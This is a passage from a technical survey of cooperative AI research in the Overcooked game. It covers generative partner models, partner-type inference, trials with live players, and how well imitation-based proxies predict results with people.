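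- The encoder reads a 100-step stretch of a recorded game and returns a range of plausible styles, with a mean and a spread for each of the 16 numbers.
- The decoder takes a style drawn from that range, together with what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action.

Training minimizes

L = −E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history) ] + β · KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) )

where q is the encoder's range of styles and N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number. (The published formula gives both terms the same sign, which must be a misprint, since the text describes the second as a penalty.) The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the loss from behavior cloning, except that the decoder now knows the style. To keep it low, the encoder has to put into z whatever sets this player's moves apart, such as the direction they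 walk.

The KL term measures how far the encoder's range is from the standard normal distribution. For a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)/2, which is 0 for m = 0 and s = 1, and about 2.3 for m = 2 and s = 0.5. Without the penalty, the encoder could place each game in its own remote region, and a style drawn at random would usually be meaningless to the decoder. If the penalty is too strong, every game gets the same range, z carries no information, and the decoder becomes a blended clone again. Liang and colleagues adjusted β to keep the total KL near 32, or 2 per number.

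To train an agent, the program draws a new z from N(0, I) at the start of each game, and the decoder plays the whole game in that style. The agent learns by PPO to maximize its average score over these partners.

The corridor game shows why a constant style matters. Suppose z is a single number, and the decoder always goes clockwise if z is positive and anticlockwise if it is negative. Each partner then goes in one direction for the whole game, so training favors the agent that watches one lap and then follows, whereas training with the blended clone favored the agent that always goes clockwise.

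The recorded games can come from people or from a partner population. Liang and colleagues recorded 100,000 games by pairing the members of a population with one another. A pool of 24 frozen policies then produces an unlimited number of partners, some with styles between those of the originals.

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, describe style in words instead. A vision-language model looks at clips of eight recorded games at a time and writes phrases that distinguish them. The clone learns to choose actions from the current state and an encoding of the phrase. During play, another network produces new encodings from recent events. On Carroll and colleagues' recordings, this clone scored 151.8 with a human proxy in Cramped Room, compared with 115.8 for the same clone without phrases. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 227.6, compared with 215.8.

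These scores measure how good the clone is as a teammate, not as a training partner. In one of Trivedi and colleagues' robot tasks, a clone given random vectors instead of the phrases also beat the plain clone, though by less, so part of the gain may not depend on what the phrases mean.

### Centering the partners on people

A few dozen human games are too few to train a generative model well from scratch, so Liang and colleagues first train it on simulated games. They then fine-tune the decoder on the human games and run those games through the encoder to find the average human style, z̄. They sample new training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I), a method they call human-adaptive sampling.

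Suppose the encoded human games in the corridor average z̄ = 0.84. A draw centered there is positive 80 percent of the time, so 80 percent of training partners go clockwise. The fixed agent then averages 160, less than the watching agent's 180. At z̄ = 1.28, 90 percent of partners go clockwise and the two agents tie. Above that value, training favors going clockwise without looking, which is the right policy if the recorded people are typical of the people the agent will meet.

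This method moves only the center of the distribution. If people have two distinct styles, which the encoder places at −2 and +2, their average is 0 and the sampling doesn't change. About two thirds of the partners then have a style between −1 and 1, where nobody in the recordings plays. Continued training of the decoder may compensate for this.

Retraining the encoder on the human games as well was riskier, and it went badly in Multi-strategy Counter, a new version of Counter Circuit in which cooks can make either onion or tomato soup. The researchers had only 11 human trajectories to train on there, compared with 37 in Counter Circuit, and concluded that the model had overfitted. A larger KL penalty largely solved the problem.

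### Simulated results and the missing tomatoes

Liang and colleagues built GAMMA models of three partner populations, made with FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. For each population, they trained one agent directly with its members and another with the GAMMA model. When paired with a human proxy, the GAMMA agents did as well as or better than the directly trained agents in all six kitchens, with the largest gains in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. Both agents' training drew only on the same population, so the benefit came from turning a short list of partners into a continuous range.

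The results with human data are less clear. With the proxy, the human-adaptive agent learned faster than the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit, but its final score was no higher. Liang and colleagues put little weight on this comparison because an agent that has trained with one clone can exploit another, and they rely on a trial with live players instead. The human-adaptive agent did better than the clone-trained agent when paired with new self-play partners.

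A generative model can fill gaps between the styles in its data, but it can't be relied on to produce one that is missing entirely. In Multi-strategy Counter, neither the agent trained on the CoMeDi population nor the one trained on a GAMMA model of that population learned to use tomatoes. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how CoMeDi selects conventions. In its mixed training games, an onion cook and a tomato cook who fill the same pot permanently ruin the soup, so CoMeDi tends not to keep both kinds of cook.

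A population can also lack tomato cooks simply because tomatoes take more walking than onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes such a kitchen, called Distant Tomato, where onion and tomato soups earn the same reward. Every agent in the FCP population settled on onions. The agent trained with that population ignored a partner who was collecting tomatoes and added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless. A GAMMA model of this population would learn only from onion cooks, but recordings of even a few people who prefer tomatoes would add the missing style to the data.

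### Inferring a partner's style during play

GAMMA changes the agent's training partners but still trains one policy to do well with them on average. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) argues that such a policy tends to become a static generalist, because learning one passable routine is easier than learning several good ones and how to tell partners apart.

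They illustrate this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and plays one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number from the letter. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. Either player can bail out for 0. Bob learns the true number after each round. Each Alice has her own code. If all codes are equally likely, a blind guess loses half a point on average, so a Bob who can't learn the code should always bail out and score 0. A Bob who remembers the revealed numbers and guesses only when he knows the answer averages about 13 points.

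In Ni and colleagues' experiment, a single best response to a small pool of Alices did about as well as a method that infers which kind of Alice it faces and picks a specialist policy. With larger pools, the single policy did worse than the inference method.

Liang and colleagues tried giving the agent its partner's z as an extra input. The agent learned faster, but its score later fell, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder. TALENTS, the method Li, Shi and colleagues introduce in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), uses a small number of partner types instead of an exact z. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes the method more fully. TALENTS uses no human data, although Li, Shi and colleagues note that human games could serve the same purpose.

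TALENTS starts with a variational autoencoder trained on games between simulated agents. Its decoder predicts the next 50 actions instead of one, so that the latent variable z reflects a player's longer plans. A clustering algorithm then sorts the encoded games into types. As the agent trains, the decoder plays each game as a partner of one type. The agent receives that type's label, which raises or lowers the agent's preference for each possible action.

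With a new partner there is no label, so the agent has to infer one. It uses an algorithm called fixed share, which keeps a weight for each of the K types. At every step, each type predicts the partner's action. If type c gave the actual action probability p_c, its weight is multiplied by p_c^η. The algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 and then evens them out a little:

w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c + α/K

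The agent then plays its response to the type with the largest weight. In the experiments, η was 0.2 and α was 0.4.

Suppose there are two types, onion carriers and servers, each with a weight of 0.5. The partner starts by carrying onions, and the carrier type assigns these actions probability 0.8 while the server type assigns them 0.4. After one step the carrier type's weight rises to 0.53, and the sharing rule reduces it to 0.52. However long the partner carries onions, this weight never goes above about 0.55. If the partner then switches to serving and the two probabilities swap, the server type has the higher weight after two steps. Without sharing, if the partner had carried onions for 1,200 steps, it would have to serve for another 1,200 before the weights were equal again.

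*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a 2,400-step game. A version without sharing kept its belief about the first partner and scored lower in the second half. When the agent switches quickly, however, one or two odd moves can make it misjudge a partner who hasn't changed.

The study also cites a mathematical guarantee for fixed share and concludes that, with a truly new partner, the agent does no worse than a best response to the most similar type seen in training. But the guarantee covers how well the types predict the partner's actions, so it doesn't limit the points lost if the best-predicting type calls for the wrong response.

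The simulated tests used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. The test partners were 12 agents trained with extra rewards for habits such as washing plates. The study compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with a best response trained directly with the population. Averaged over three training populations, the scores were:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response to the population |
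|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

Neither generative method helped in Forced Coordination. The study suggests that many of the generated partners play badly, and in this kitchen a bad partner prevents any soup from being made, so the agent gets little reward to learn from. The study's sampling rule makes this worse by choosing difficult partners more often. GAMMA also did worse than the plain best response in Ring, entirely because of one of the three populations, so its advantage is less consistent than in Liang and colleagues' own tests.

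Inference accounts for only part of the TALENTS score. When the researchers varied the number of types, the agent scored 651 with a single type, which leaves nothing to infer. It scored 702 with two types, 620 with four, 866 with the 11 chosen by the clustering algorithm, and 725 with 14. The jump at 11 supports the method, but the uneven pattern suggests that chance also affected the scores.

A single policy can also learn to recognize its partner without being given a list of types. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with memory on varied partners and kitchens at once. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's actions. The partner's skill level could then be read from the agent's internal state, and removing the prediction task clearly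 lowered the agent's cross-play scores. In a small game where two players must meet at one of two goals, this agent scored about twice as much with new partners and new goal positions as a self-play agent trained on varied maps alone.

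## Trials with live players

Unlike a frozen policy, a live player can learn the agent's habits and adapt to them. A trial with people therefore measures both how well the agent was trained and how well the person compensates for the agent's flaws. Most of these trials are small and short. Researchers recruit players through an online marketplace, have them play Overcooked in a web browser for about a minute at a time, and compare the agents' average scores. These averages often differ by one or two soups per game, or 20 to 40 points.

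Trials from 2019, 2021 and 2024 included a clone-trained agent, and its rank was different each time.

### Sixty players with one type of agent each

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each with one type of partner, either a self-play agent, a population-based agent or a clone-trained agent. Each person played one 400-step game, about a minute long, in each of the five kitchens. The kitchens came in a fixed order, the same one earlier players had followed when recording the games used for cloning.

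The clone-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of about .002 for the type of agent (F(2, 224) = 6.49). After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value for the clone-trained agent's lead was .01 against the self-play agent and below .01 against the agent from population-based training.

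A person paired with the clone-trained agent also outscored two people playing together in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. The human pairs had played games three times as long, and the researchers counted only the first 400 steps, so those players had no reason to hurry a last soup before step 400. Carroll and colleagues expect this to matter little. They infer that the agent would probably beat a clone used directly as a partner, since imitators rarely outplay the people they copy, but the trial did not test this.

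These figures leave out 41 games: 15 with the population-based agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the clone-trained agent. If all 60 people played all five kitchens, that is 14 percent of the games. In some of the excluded games, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way instead of trying to cook. The researchers had told players that their partners were AI agents, and suspect these people were testing where the agents would fail.

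Excluding games in which the player never tried is reasonable, but the researchers identified these games by inspecting them afterwards. A player who gives up because the agent keeps blocking the corridor can look much like one who never tried, and the trial was meant to count the games where the agent made the player give up.

After the paper restored excluded games, the lead over population-based training still had a p-value below .01, but the p-value for the lead over self-play rose to .06. The new analysis seems to restore only some of the 41 games, because each restored game adds one error degree of freedom and the total rises by only 26, from 224 to 250. For the overall effect of agent type, the paper reports F(2, 250) = 4.10 with a p-value below .01, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about .018.

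The p-values may also be too small for a different reason. The analysis adjusted for kitchen and for "player index", which in Overcooked normally means which of the two cooks a person controls. If that is what it means here, the analysis treated each game as independent, although each person contributed about four. Suppose two games by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, because some people are simply faster. The variance of a group's average then grows by a factor of

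1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9

and a corrected p-value of .01 becomes roughly .09. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but some correlation is almost certain. The 2019 trial is therefore decent evidence that the clone-trained agent beat a weak form of population-based training and suggestive evidence that it beat self-play.

### 114 players with every type of agent

Strouse and colleagues had every participant play with every type of agent, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. They recruited 114 people on Prolific, another marketplace for paid studies, and accepted only US residents with a good record in earlier studies. After reading instructions and playing a practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, with the agents and kitchens in random order. After every two games, they said which of those two partners they preferred,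 and how strongly, on a five-point scale.

Players received a base payment of $4 plus 10 cents per soup, which gave them a reason to cook instead of toying with the agent. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game.

There were five types of agent: self-play, population play, clone-trained, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), and a version of FCP without the early checkpoints in its partner pool. Each type played about 456 of the 2,280 games. The table gives the t statistics, which are the differences between two agents divided by their standard errors, for soups delivered and for stated preference:

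| Comparison | Soups delivered | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| FCP over self-play | 12.3 (p < .001) | 4.9 (p < .001) |
| FCP over population play | 8.2 (p < .001) | 2.5 (p = .011) |
| FCP over clone-trained | 7.8 (p < .001) | 2.0 (p = .047) |
| FCP over FCP without early checkpoints | 14.4 (p < .001) | 3.0 (p = .003) |
| Clone-trained over self-play | 4.5 (p < .001) | not reported |
| Clone-trained over population play | no significant difference | 3.1 (p = .003) |

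The t statistics for FCP's lead over the clone-trained agent (7.8) and the clone-trained agent's lead over self-play (4.5) add up to the t statistic for FCP's lead over self-play (12.3). The standard errors must therefore be nearly equal, so the t statistics are roughly proportional to the leads. By this measure, FCP's lead over the clone-trained agent was about 1.7 times the clone-trained agent's lead over self-play. FCP also scored at least as well as every other agent in each kitchen.

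The trial used more people and a stronger design than the 2019 study, and confirmed its result that a clone-trained agent beats self-play. FCP, an agent trained without any human data, did better still. Without the early checkpoints, though, FCP made so many fewer deliveries that it may have been no better than self-play.

The results for people's preferences were weaker than those for the scores. The preference for FCP over the clone-trained agent has a p-value of .047, and Strouse and colleagues mention correcting for multiple comparisons only for the deliveries. FCP was in four preference tests, so this preference would not be significant after a simple correction, which would require a p-value below .0125. Participants also sometimes preferred other agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. People liked the clone-trained agent more than the population-play agent, although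 it delivered no more soup.

Two measurements of the agents' behavior help explain the scores. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the FCP agent spent more of its time moving than any other agent, 35 percent of steps on average. Strouse and colleagues read this as a sign that it collided less, and one participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In the kitchens with two pots, they also measured how unevenly each player used them, on a scale from 0 (both equally) to 1 (only one). People scored 0.14 and the FCP agent 0.11, so the agent used its preferred pot about 55 percent of the time. All the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

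"All the others" includes the clone-trained agent, which is odd because in the 2019 experiments that agent had learned to use both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, and Carroll and colleagues thought this was one reason for its success. The two research groups used the same training method but apparently got agents with different habits.

### Eighty players and a kitchen with tomatoes

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people from Prolific, in random order and in one-minute games. They used only the two kitchens that they considered most complex, Counter Circuit and their own Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomato soup. Eight of the agents come in pairs. In each pair, one agent trained directly with a set of partners, and the other trained with a GAMMA model of the same source, which generates partners in many styles. The ninth agent, with human-adaptive sampling, drew on both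 a MEP population and human recordings. These are the average scores:

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
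| MEP population and human recordings | | 91.1 | | 93.1 |

In Multi-strategy Counter, the clone-trained agent, which trained directly on human recordings, beat all three agents that trained directly with artificial populations, by one soup over MEP and by more than two over the other two. In Counter Circuit, it scored well below MEP and slightly below CoMeDi, but twice as much as FCP.

The human-adaptive agent had the highest average score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier method by 60 percent in Counter Circuit and 43 percent in Multi-strategy Counter. In their table of scores, however, the leads are 20 percent (over MEP) and 9 percent (over the clone-trained agent), and the 9 percent lead is not significant (p = .43).

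Adding human recordings to the MEP population raised the GAMMA agent's score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 4.8 in Multi-strategy Counter, compared with using the MEP population alone. If the reported standard errors are independent, those gains are 2.8 and 1.2 standard errors. Adding human data to a good artificial population therefore seems to have raised the score by about half a soup in Counter Circuit and possibly not at all in Multi-strategy Counter.

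The players also rated each partner. The ratings mostly followed the scores, and players generally rated the GAMMA agents more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. But in Counter Circuit, they rated the CoMeDi agent highly although MEP scored higher. In Multi-strategy Counter, they rated the GAMMA agent based on human recordings above the clone-trained agent, although the clone-trained agent had scored higher.

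Players' comments on the clone-trained agent suggest why. One player wrote that the agent "was doing its own thing", and another wrote that it did everything itself and ignored the onions they had placed on the counter. An agent like that can score well without much cooperation.

### Why the 2021 and 2024 trials disagree

FCP beat the clone-trained agent by a wide margin in 2021, but in 2024 it lost by 27 points in one kitchen and 51 in the other. Liang and colleagues also publish an earlier, superseded set of scores from people, in which the clone-trained agent beat FCP by 61.8 to 32.1 in Counter Circuit and 97.7 to 44.2 in Multi-strategy Counter.

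Liang and colleagues stress the complexity of the new kitchen. This explanation fits Multi-strategy Counter well, because the CoMeDi population had no agents that cooked tomatoes, while recordings of people can include players who do.

Complexity can't be the whole explanation, however, because the agents' ranking also reversed in Counter Circuit, a kitchen both trials used. FCP did at least as well there as the clone-trained agent in 2021, but half as well in 2024. Since the kitchen was the same, the agents or the players must have differed between the trials.

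The 2021 clones learned from about 6,000 decisions per kitchen, while the 2024 clones for Counter Circuit used the larger 2019 recordings. Zhang and colleagues, who later reused the same data-processing code, trained on 13 of those games, or about 31,000 decisions. If the 2024 split was similar, its clone had about five times as much data as the 2021 clones. More data should make the clone a better partner and might account for a better clone-trained agent, but it doesn't explain why FCP did so badly.

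The FCP agents also differed. Strouse and colleagues trained theirs with 96 partners for a billion steps. Liang and colleagues used 24 partners, from eight self-play agents, and trained for 100 million steps, compared with 150 million for their agents that learned from human data. Judging by the 2021 simulations with pools of different sizes, the smaller pool alone should have reduced performance only slightly. The shorter training may matter more, although the MEP agent also trained for 100 million steps and did well with people in Counter Circuit. Network design and the agent's view of the kitchen differed too.

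Other researchers' results show how much the ranking of these methods depends on who trains them. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained FCP and MEP agents for a simulated comparison, and FCP had the higher cross-play score in Counter Circuit, 107 to 83. Cross-play does not involve people, but when Liang and colleagues tested the methods with people in the same kitchen, MEP led 76 to 26.

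The design of the trials is a less likely cause. In both, players were recruited on Prolific, and each played one-minute games with several types of agent in random order. The 2021 players earned a bonus for every soup, and the average covered five kitchens, including three where the clones played reasonably well. Neither the bonus nor the mix of kitchens would obviously favor FCP over a clone-trained agent.

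The most likely explanation is that each trial included one weak agent. The 2021 clone-trained agent relied on little data and used only one pot, and the 2024 FCP agent was a reduced version of the original. If so, neither result settles which approach is better in general. In the 2024 trial, both agents were baselines for the method under test, so the researchers had no particular reason to favor either one. But they trained the clone-trained agent for longer than the FCP agent.

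In the 2024 trial, agents trained with the best artificial populations kept up with those trained on human data. MEP beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit by 23 points. In Multi-strategy Counter, MEP with GAMMA scored 88.3 against 85.3, a difference well within the error. The trial did contradict the claim that a simple self-play population is enough to make recordings of people unnecessary in every kitchen.

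### Trials since 2025

Later trials have mostly compared methods that use no human data with one another. Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people on Prolific, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, and had them play 200-step games. Their agent had trained by self-play on randomly generated kitchens, but never on these two. They mainly compared it with E3T, a self-play method that mixes random moves into the partner's play and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. E3T and the other methods they compared had trained on the kitchen used in the test.

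The cross-environment agent scored significantly more than FCP (p < .001) but less than E3T. In the seven-question survey after each game, however, players rated it the most adaptive, most consistent, least frustrating and most enjoyable partner. A version with some extra practice in the test kitchen also had significantly better ratings than E3T (p < .01). The cross-environment agent collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that this deference lowers its score, because an agent that follows its partner's lead does so even when the partner is playing inefficiently.

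The researchers also paired people with agents trained in only one kitchen and had them play in a different one. People rated these agents the most frustrating partners. A clone-trained agent of the 2019 kind, with one clone per kitchen, would presumably face the same difficulty, but the trial did not include one.

Kang and colleagues tested their agent in all five original kitchens, with 40 players and one-minute games. They hid which method controlled the partner and balanced the order of the methods across players. Their agent trains with partners that lose points near certain states and so have to find other ways to cook. It had the highest score in every kitchen, while earlier methods did well only in some. It also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered and the best ratings for smooth coordination on a seven-point scale. Collisions per soup is a fairer measure than collisions per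 game, because a partner can avoid collisions by standing in a corner. The comparison included self-play, FCP, MEP, E3T, GAMMA and the cross-environment agent, but no clone-trained agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest trial of 2026 in this group. They randomly assigned 73 people to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The team's own agent had trained on varied partners and varied kitchens together, again without practice in the test kitchens. It scored significantly higher than the other five, and people rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. The other five agents were FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, the cross-environment agent and PACE, which earns a reward for identifying its partner. None of the six had trained with a cloned human model.

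In this trial, Zhang and colleagues also used the agent's internal state to estimate how skilled its human partners were. Those classed as highly skilled reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the estimates matched reported experience only loosely. The agent predicted people's moves at rates above chance, and more accurately in games with higher scores.

Two trials used different versions of the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that the TALENTS agent, which infers its partner's type during play, also did better than earlier methods in an online trial with people. Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 people for teams of two people and one agent, and recorded 90 games. They report that their agent, which steers a team towards patterns that scored well in training, outperformed methods based on partner diversity. This result is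 harder to compare with the others because two competent people can run the kitchen themselves, regardless of what the agent does.

The table puts the trials in the standard game, and the three-cook trial, side by side:

| Trial | People | What each person played | Types of agent | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | 5 kitchens with one type of agent | Self-play, population-based, clone-trained | Clone-trained |
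| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 114 | 20 games in 5 kitchens with all types | Self-play, population play, clone-trained, two versions of FCP | FCP |
| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | 80 | Games with 9 agents; 2 kitchens in the trial | FCP, CoMeDi, MEP and clone-trained, each with and without GAMMA; human-adaptive GAMMA | Human-adaptive GAMMA |
| Jha and colleagues, 2025 | 80 | 1 of 2 kitchens | Self-play, FCP, E3T, cross-environment | E3T |
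| Kang and colleagues, 2026 | 40 | Several agents; 5 kitchens in the trial | Self-play, FCP, MEP, E3T, GAMMA, cross-environment, state blocking | State blocking |
| Sheng and Paleja, 2026 | 30 | Teams of two people and one agent | Team steering, diversity-based methods | Team steering |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 73 | 6 games in 1 of 2 kitchens | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, cross-environment, varied partners and kitchens | Varied partners and kitchens |

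These results are weak evidence that the agent with varied partners and kitchens would beat a clone-trained one. It beat MEP in 2026, and MEP beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit in 2024, but agents with the same method name can differ greatly in quality. FCP, for example, beat the clone-trained agent in 2021 and lost to it in 2024.

In nearly every row, the highest-scoring agent is the one the researchers designed themselves. The exception is the 2025 trial, where the new agent scored lower than E3T but was rated higher. This pattern does not mean the results are wrong, since researchers naturally publish methods that work and know best how to tune their own. But a baseline's poor score is weaker evidence than the winner's good one.

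### What a one-minute game can measure

Most players in these trials are young people who do paid online studies. In the 2024 trial, 83 percent were under 38 and about half described themselves as new to Overcooked. The 2021 trial accepted only US residents, and the 2025 trial only fluent English speakers. Jha and colleagues point out that the language requirement could bias the results, because cultural habits affect both how people play and how they judge a partner. If people in one country tend to pass each other on the right, an agent with the same habit will look more cooperative there than elsewhere.

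One minute is also very little time to learn how a partner plays. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose as people played more games, so players were learning the game, the agents or both. Randomizing the order of the agents spreads this learning evenly across them, but the results still describe partners in their first minute together. An agent with rigid but learnable habits might do much better after an hour, and an agent that adapts to beginners might lose its advantage once those players become experts.

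Recent trials mostly use Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring because researchers consider them the hardest of the original kitchens. They are also the kitchens where partners can walk in opposite directions and block each other, so they favor agents that are good at giving way. An agent's rank there may not hold in Forced Coordination, where the cooks can't collide.

A more serious difficulty is that people cover for a poor partner. Each pair shares one score, and a capable person can earn much of it alone. Carroll and colleagues estimate that one person alone in Counter Circuit can earn roughly 60 points in 400 steps. If the one-minute games in the 2024 trial also ran for 400 steps, pairs with five of the nine agents tested in that kitchen, including the clone-trained agent, averaged less than this. Those players were often beginners and the figure of 60 is rough, so this doesn't show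 that they would have done better without the agent. They might have, but the trials of 2019, 2021 and 2024 could not check this. A control condition with a motionless partner would have shown how much of each score the person could have earned alone.

When people cover for an agent's weaknesses, the score gaps between agents usually narrow. Suppose a good agent would add 60 points and a bad one 10 when paired with a person who never changes their routine. If a real person notices the bad agent's weakness and recovers half of the missing 50 points by doing more of the work, the measured difference falls to 25 points. Agents with similar scores can therefore require very different amounts of work from the person. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the clone-trained agent's lead over self-play was smaller with people than in simulation.

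The main argument for asking people what they thought is that ratings can reveal effort that the score does not show. They may have done so for the 2021 population-play agent, which matched the clone-trained agent on soup score but not on player preference. But in the 2025 trial, the seven ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.87, where 1 means that all the answers rise and fall together. People who enjoyed a game probably gave the agent good marks for everything, so a high mark for "adapted to me" is not independent evidence that the agent adapted.

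Collision counts don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they come closest to measuring how often an agent got in a person's way. But they don't show who stepped aside. An agent that always walks clockwise might collide with a person twice and then never again, because the person has learned to go clockwise too. An agent that adapts might also collide twice and then change direction itself. Both games would have the same score and collision count, and only a step-by-step record of who changed course would distinguish them.

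## How well imitated players predict results with people

Researchers can't recruit live players to test every version of an agent, so they usually rank agents by their score with a human proxy. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes proxies as the most widely used test partners in Overcooked research. These rankings are useful only if tests with people would produce roughly the same order.

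### Predicting a person's next move

Carroll and colleagues tested their models on recordings of people playing with AI agents. At each step, a model assigned a probability to each of the six actions, and the researchers compared these with what the person did. They measured the fit by cross-entropy loss and, as a second measure, by accuracy, the share of moves predicted correctly. Besides the clone and the proxy, they tested the self-play and population-based agents as models of people. Treating a self-play agent this way is reasonable because it has only trained with partners who act as it does.

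The clone and the proxy predicted people fairly well. The self-play and population-based agents predicted them badly, and were often nearly certain of a move that the person didn't make. Cross-entropy has no upper limit in such cases (a probability of 0.0001 for the actual move gives a loss of 9.2), so the researchers counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which caps the loss for one move at 6.9. The clones' worst predictions were around 0.01, so the cap mostly helped the two poor predictors and made the reported gap smaller than the true one.

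Pauses may account for part of the clones' advantage, because a model that captures only how often people stand still will beat one that expects constant movement. Neither measure separates this from predicting which way a person will carry an onion. A clone can also predict single moves well without playing like a person. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the clone that never delivered a soup had a lower loss than the clones that could cook.

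### Why the gain shrank with people

The clone-trained agent's lead over self-play was smaller in live games than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. A person who keeps colliding with the agent learns to wait or go around it, while the proxy keeps walking into it. People's learning helps the self-play agent most because its behavior is the most rigid.

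They offer this as a guess. The clone-trained agent was also better prepared for the proxy than for people, which would shrink the lead too, and the 2019 trial can't separate the two effects.

If people's learning is the main cause, the proxy isn't always at fault when its results differ from those with live players. An agent may do poorly with the proxy and well with people because the people put effort into adapting to it. The proxy's score is still useful then, because it shows how well the agent does with a partner who doesn't adapt to it.

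### Do the rankings agree?

In several studies, the same method did best with the proxy and with people. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, FCP scored highest with the proxy and with 114 people, and removing the early checkpoints from its partner pool greatly reduced its performance in both tests. Kang and colleagues' state-blocking agent scored highest in all five layouts, both with the proxy and with 40 people. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on varied partners and kitchens had the highest average with the proxy over five layouts, and it also did best with people in the two layouts they tested live. But in each study, the best method was the researchers' own new one. A method that did best with the proxy and then lost with people would be harder to publish, so the published studies probably overstate how often the two results agree.

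Proxy results predict the size of a lead with people less well. When paired with the proxy, Liang and colleagues' GAMMA agents at least matched the directly trained agents in every kitchen. When paired with people in Counter Circuit, they outscored the directly trained agents by 32 points for the FCP population but only 5 for the MEP population, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .64).

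Liang and colleagues' results also include the clearest case of a large difference that appeared with people but not with the proxy. In Counter Circuit, the human-adaptive agent scored no higher than the clone-trained agent when paired with the proxy, but with people it scored 91 to the clone-trained agent's 54. They had left clone-trained agents out of their main proxy comparison because they expected these agents to exploit the proxy.

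Poor results with simulated partners did predict poor results with people for one design, the Multi-strategy Counter agent whose retrained encoder had overfitted. In an early live trial, it scored 34 with people, while the version that kept the old encoder scored 104.

Two studies give the full order of several agents under both tests. Wang and colleagues had 145 people play with seven agents in two layouts, and published a comparison of five of them. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom*, tested four with 31 people. The agents include HSP, whose training partners have hidden preferences, and COLE, which keeps adding partners to its population during training. The numbers in the table are average scores:

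| Study and layout | Order with the human proxy | Order with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Coordination Ring | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play |
| Wang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play |
| Biswas and colleagues, Counter Circuit | HSP 160, MEP 140, COLE 100, FCP 100 | COLE 76, MEP 50, HSP 41, FCP 23 |
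| Biswas and colleagues, Forced Coordination | COLE 200, MEP 180, HSP 180, FCP 120 | HSP 61, COLE 57, MEP 44, FCP 35 |

Wang and colleagues compare the orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP each move two places, so Σd² = 8 and the rank correlation is r = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. In Coordination Ring, r is 0.9. With five agents, a correlation of 0.6 or higher would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. The self-play agent raises both correlations because it ranks last everywhere. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.8 in Coordination Ring and 0.2 in Counter Circuit.

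In the smaller trial, HSP, MEP and COLE finished Counter Circuit in exactly the opposite order with people. (The paper's text calls MEP the best agent with the proxy, but its table gives HSP the higher score. COLE isn't first in either version.)

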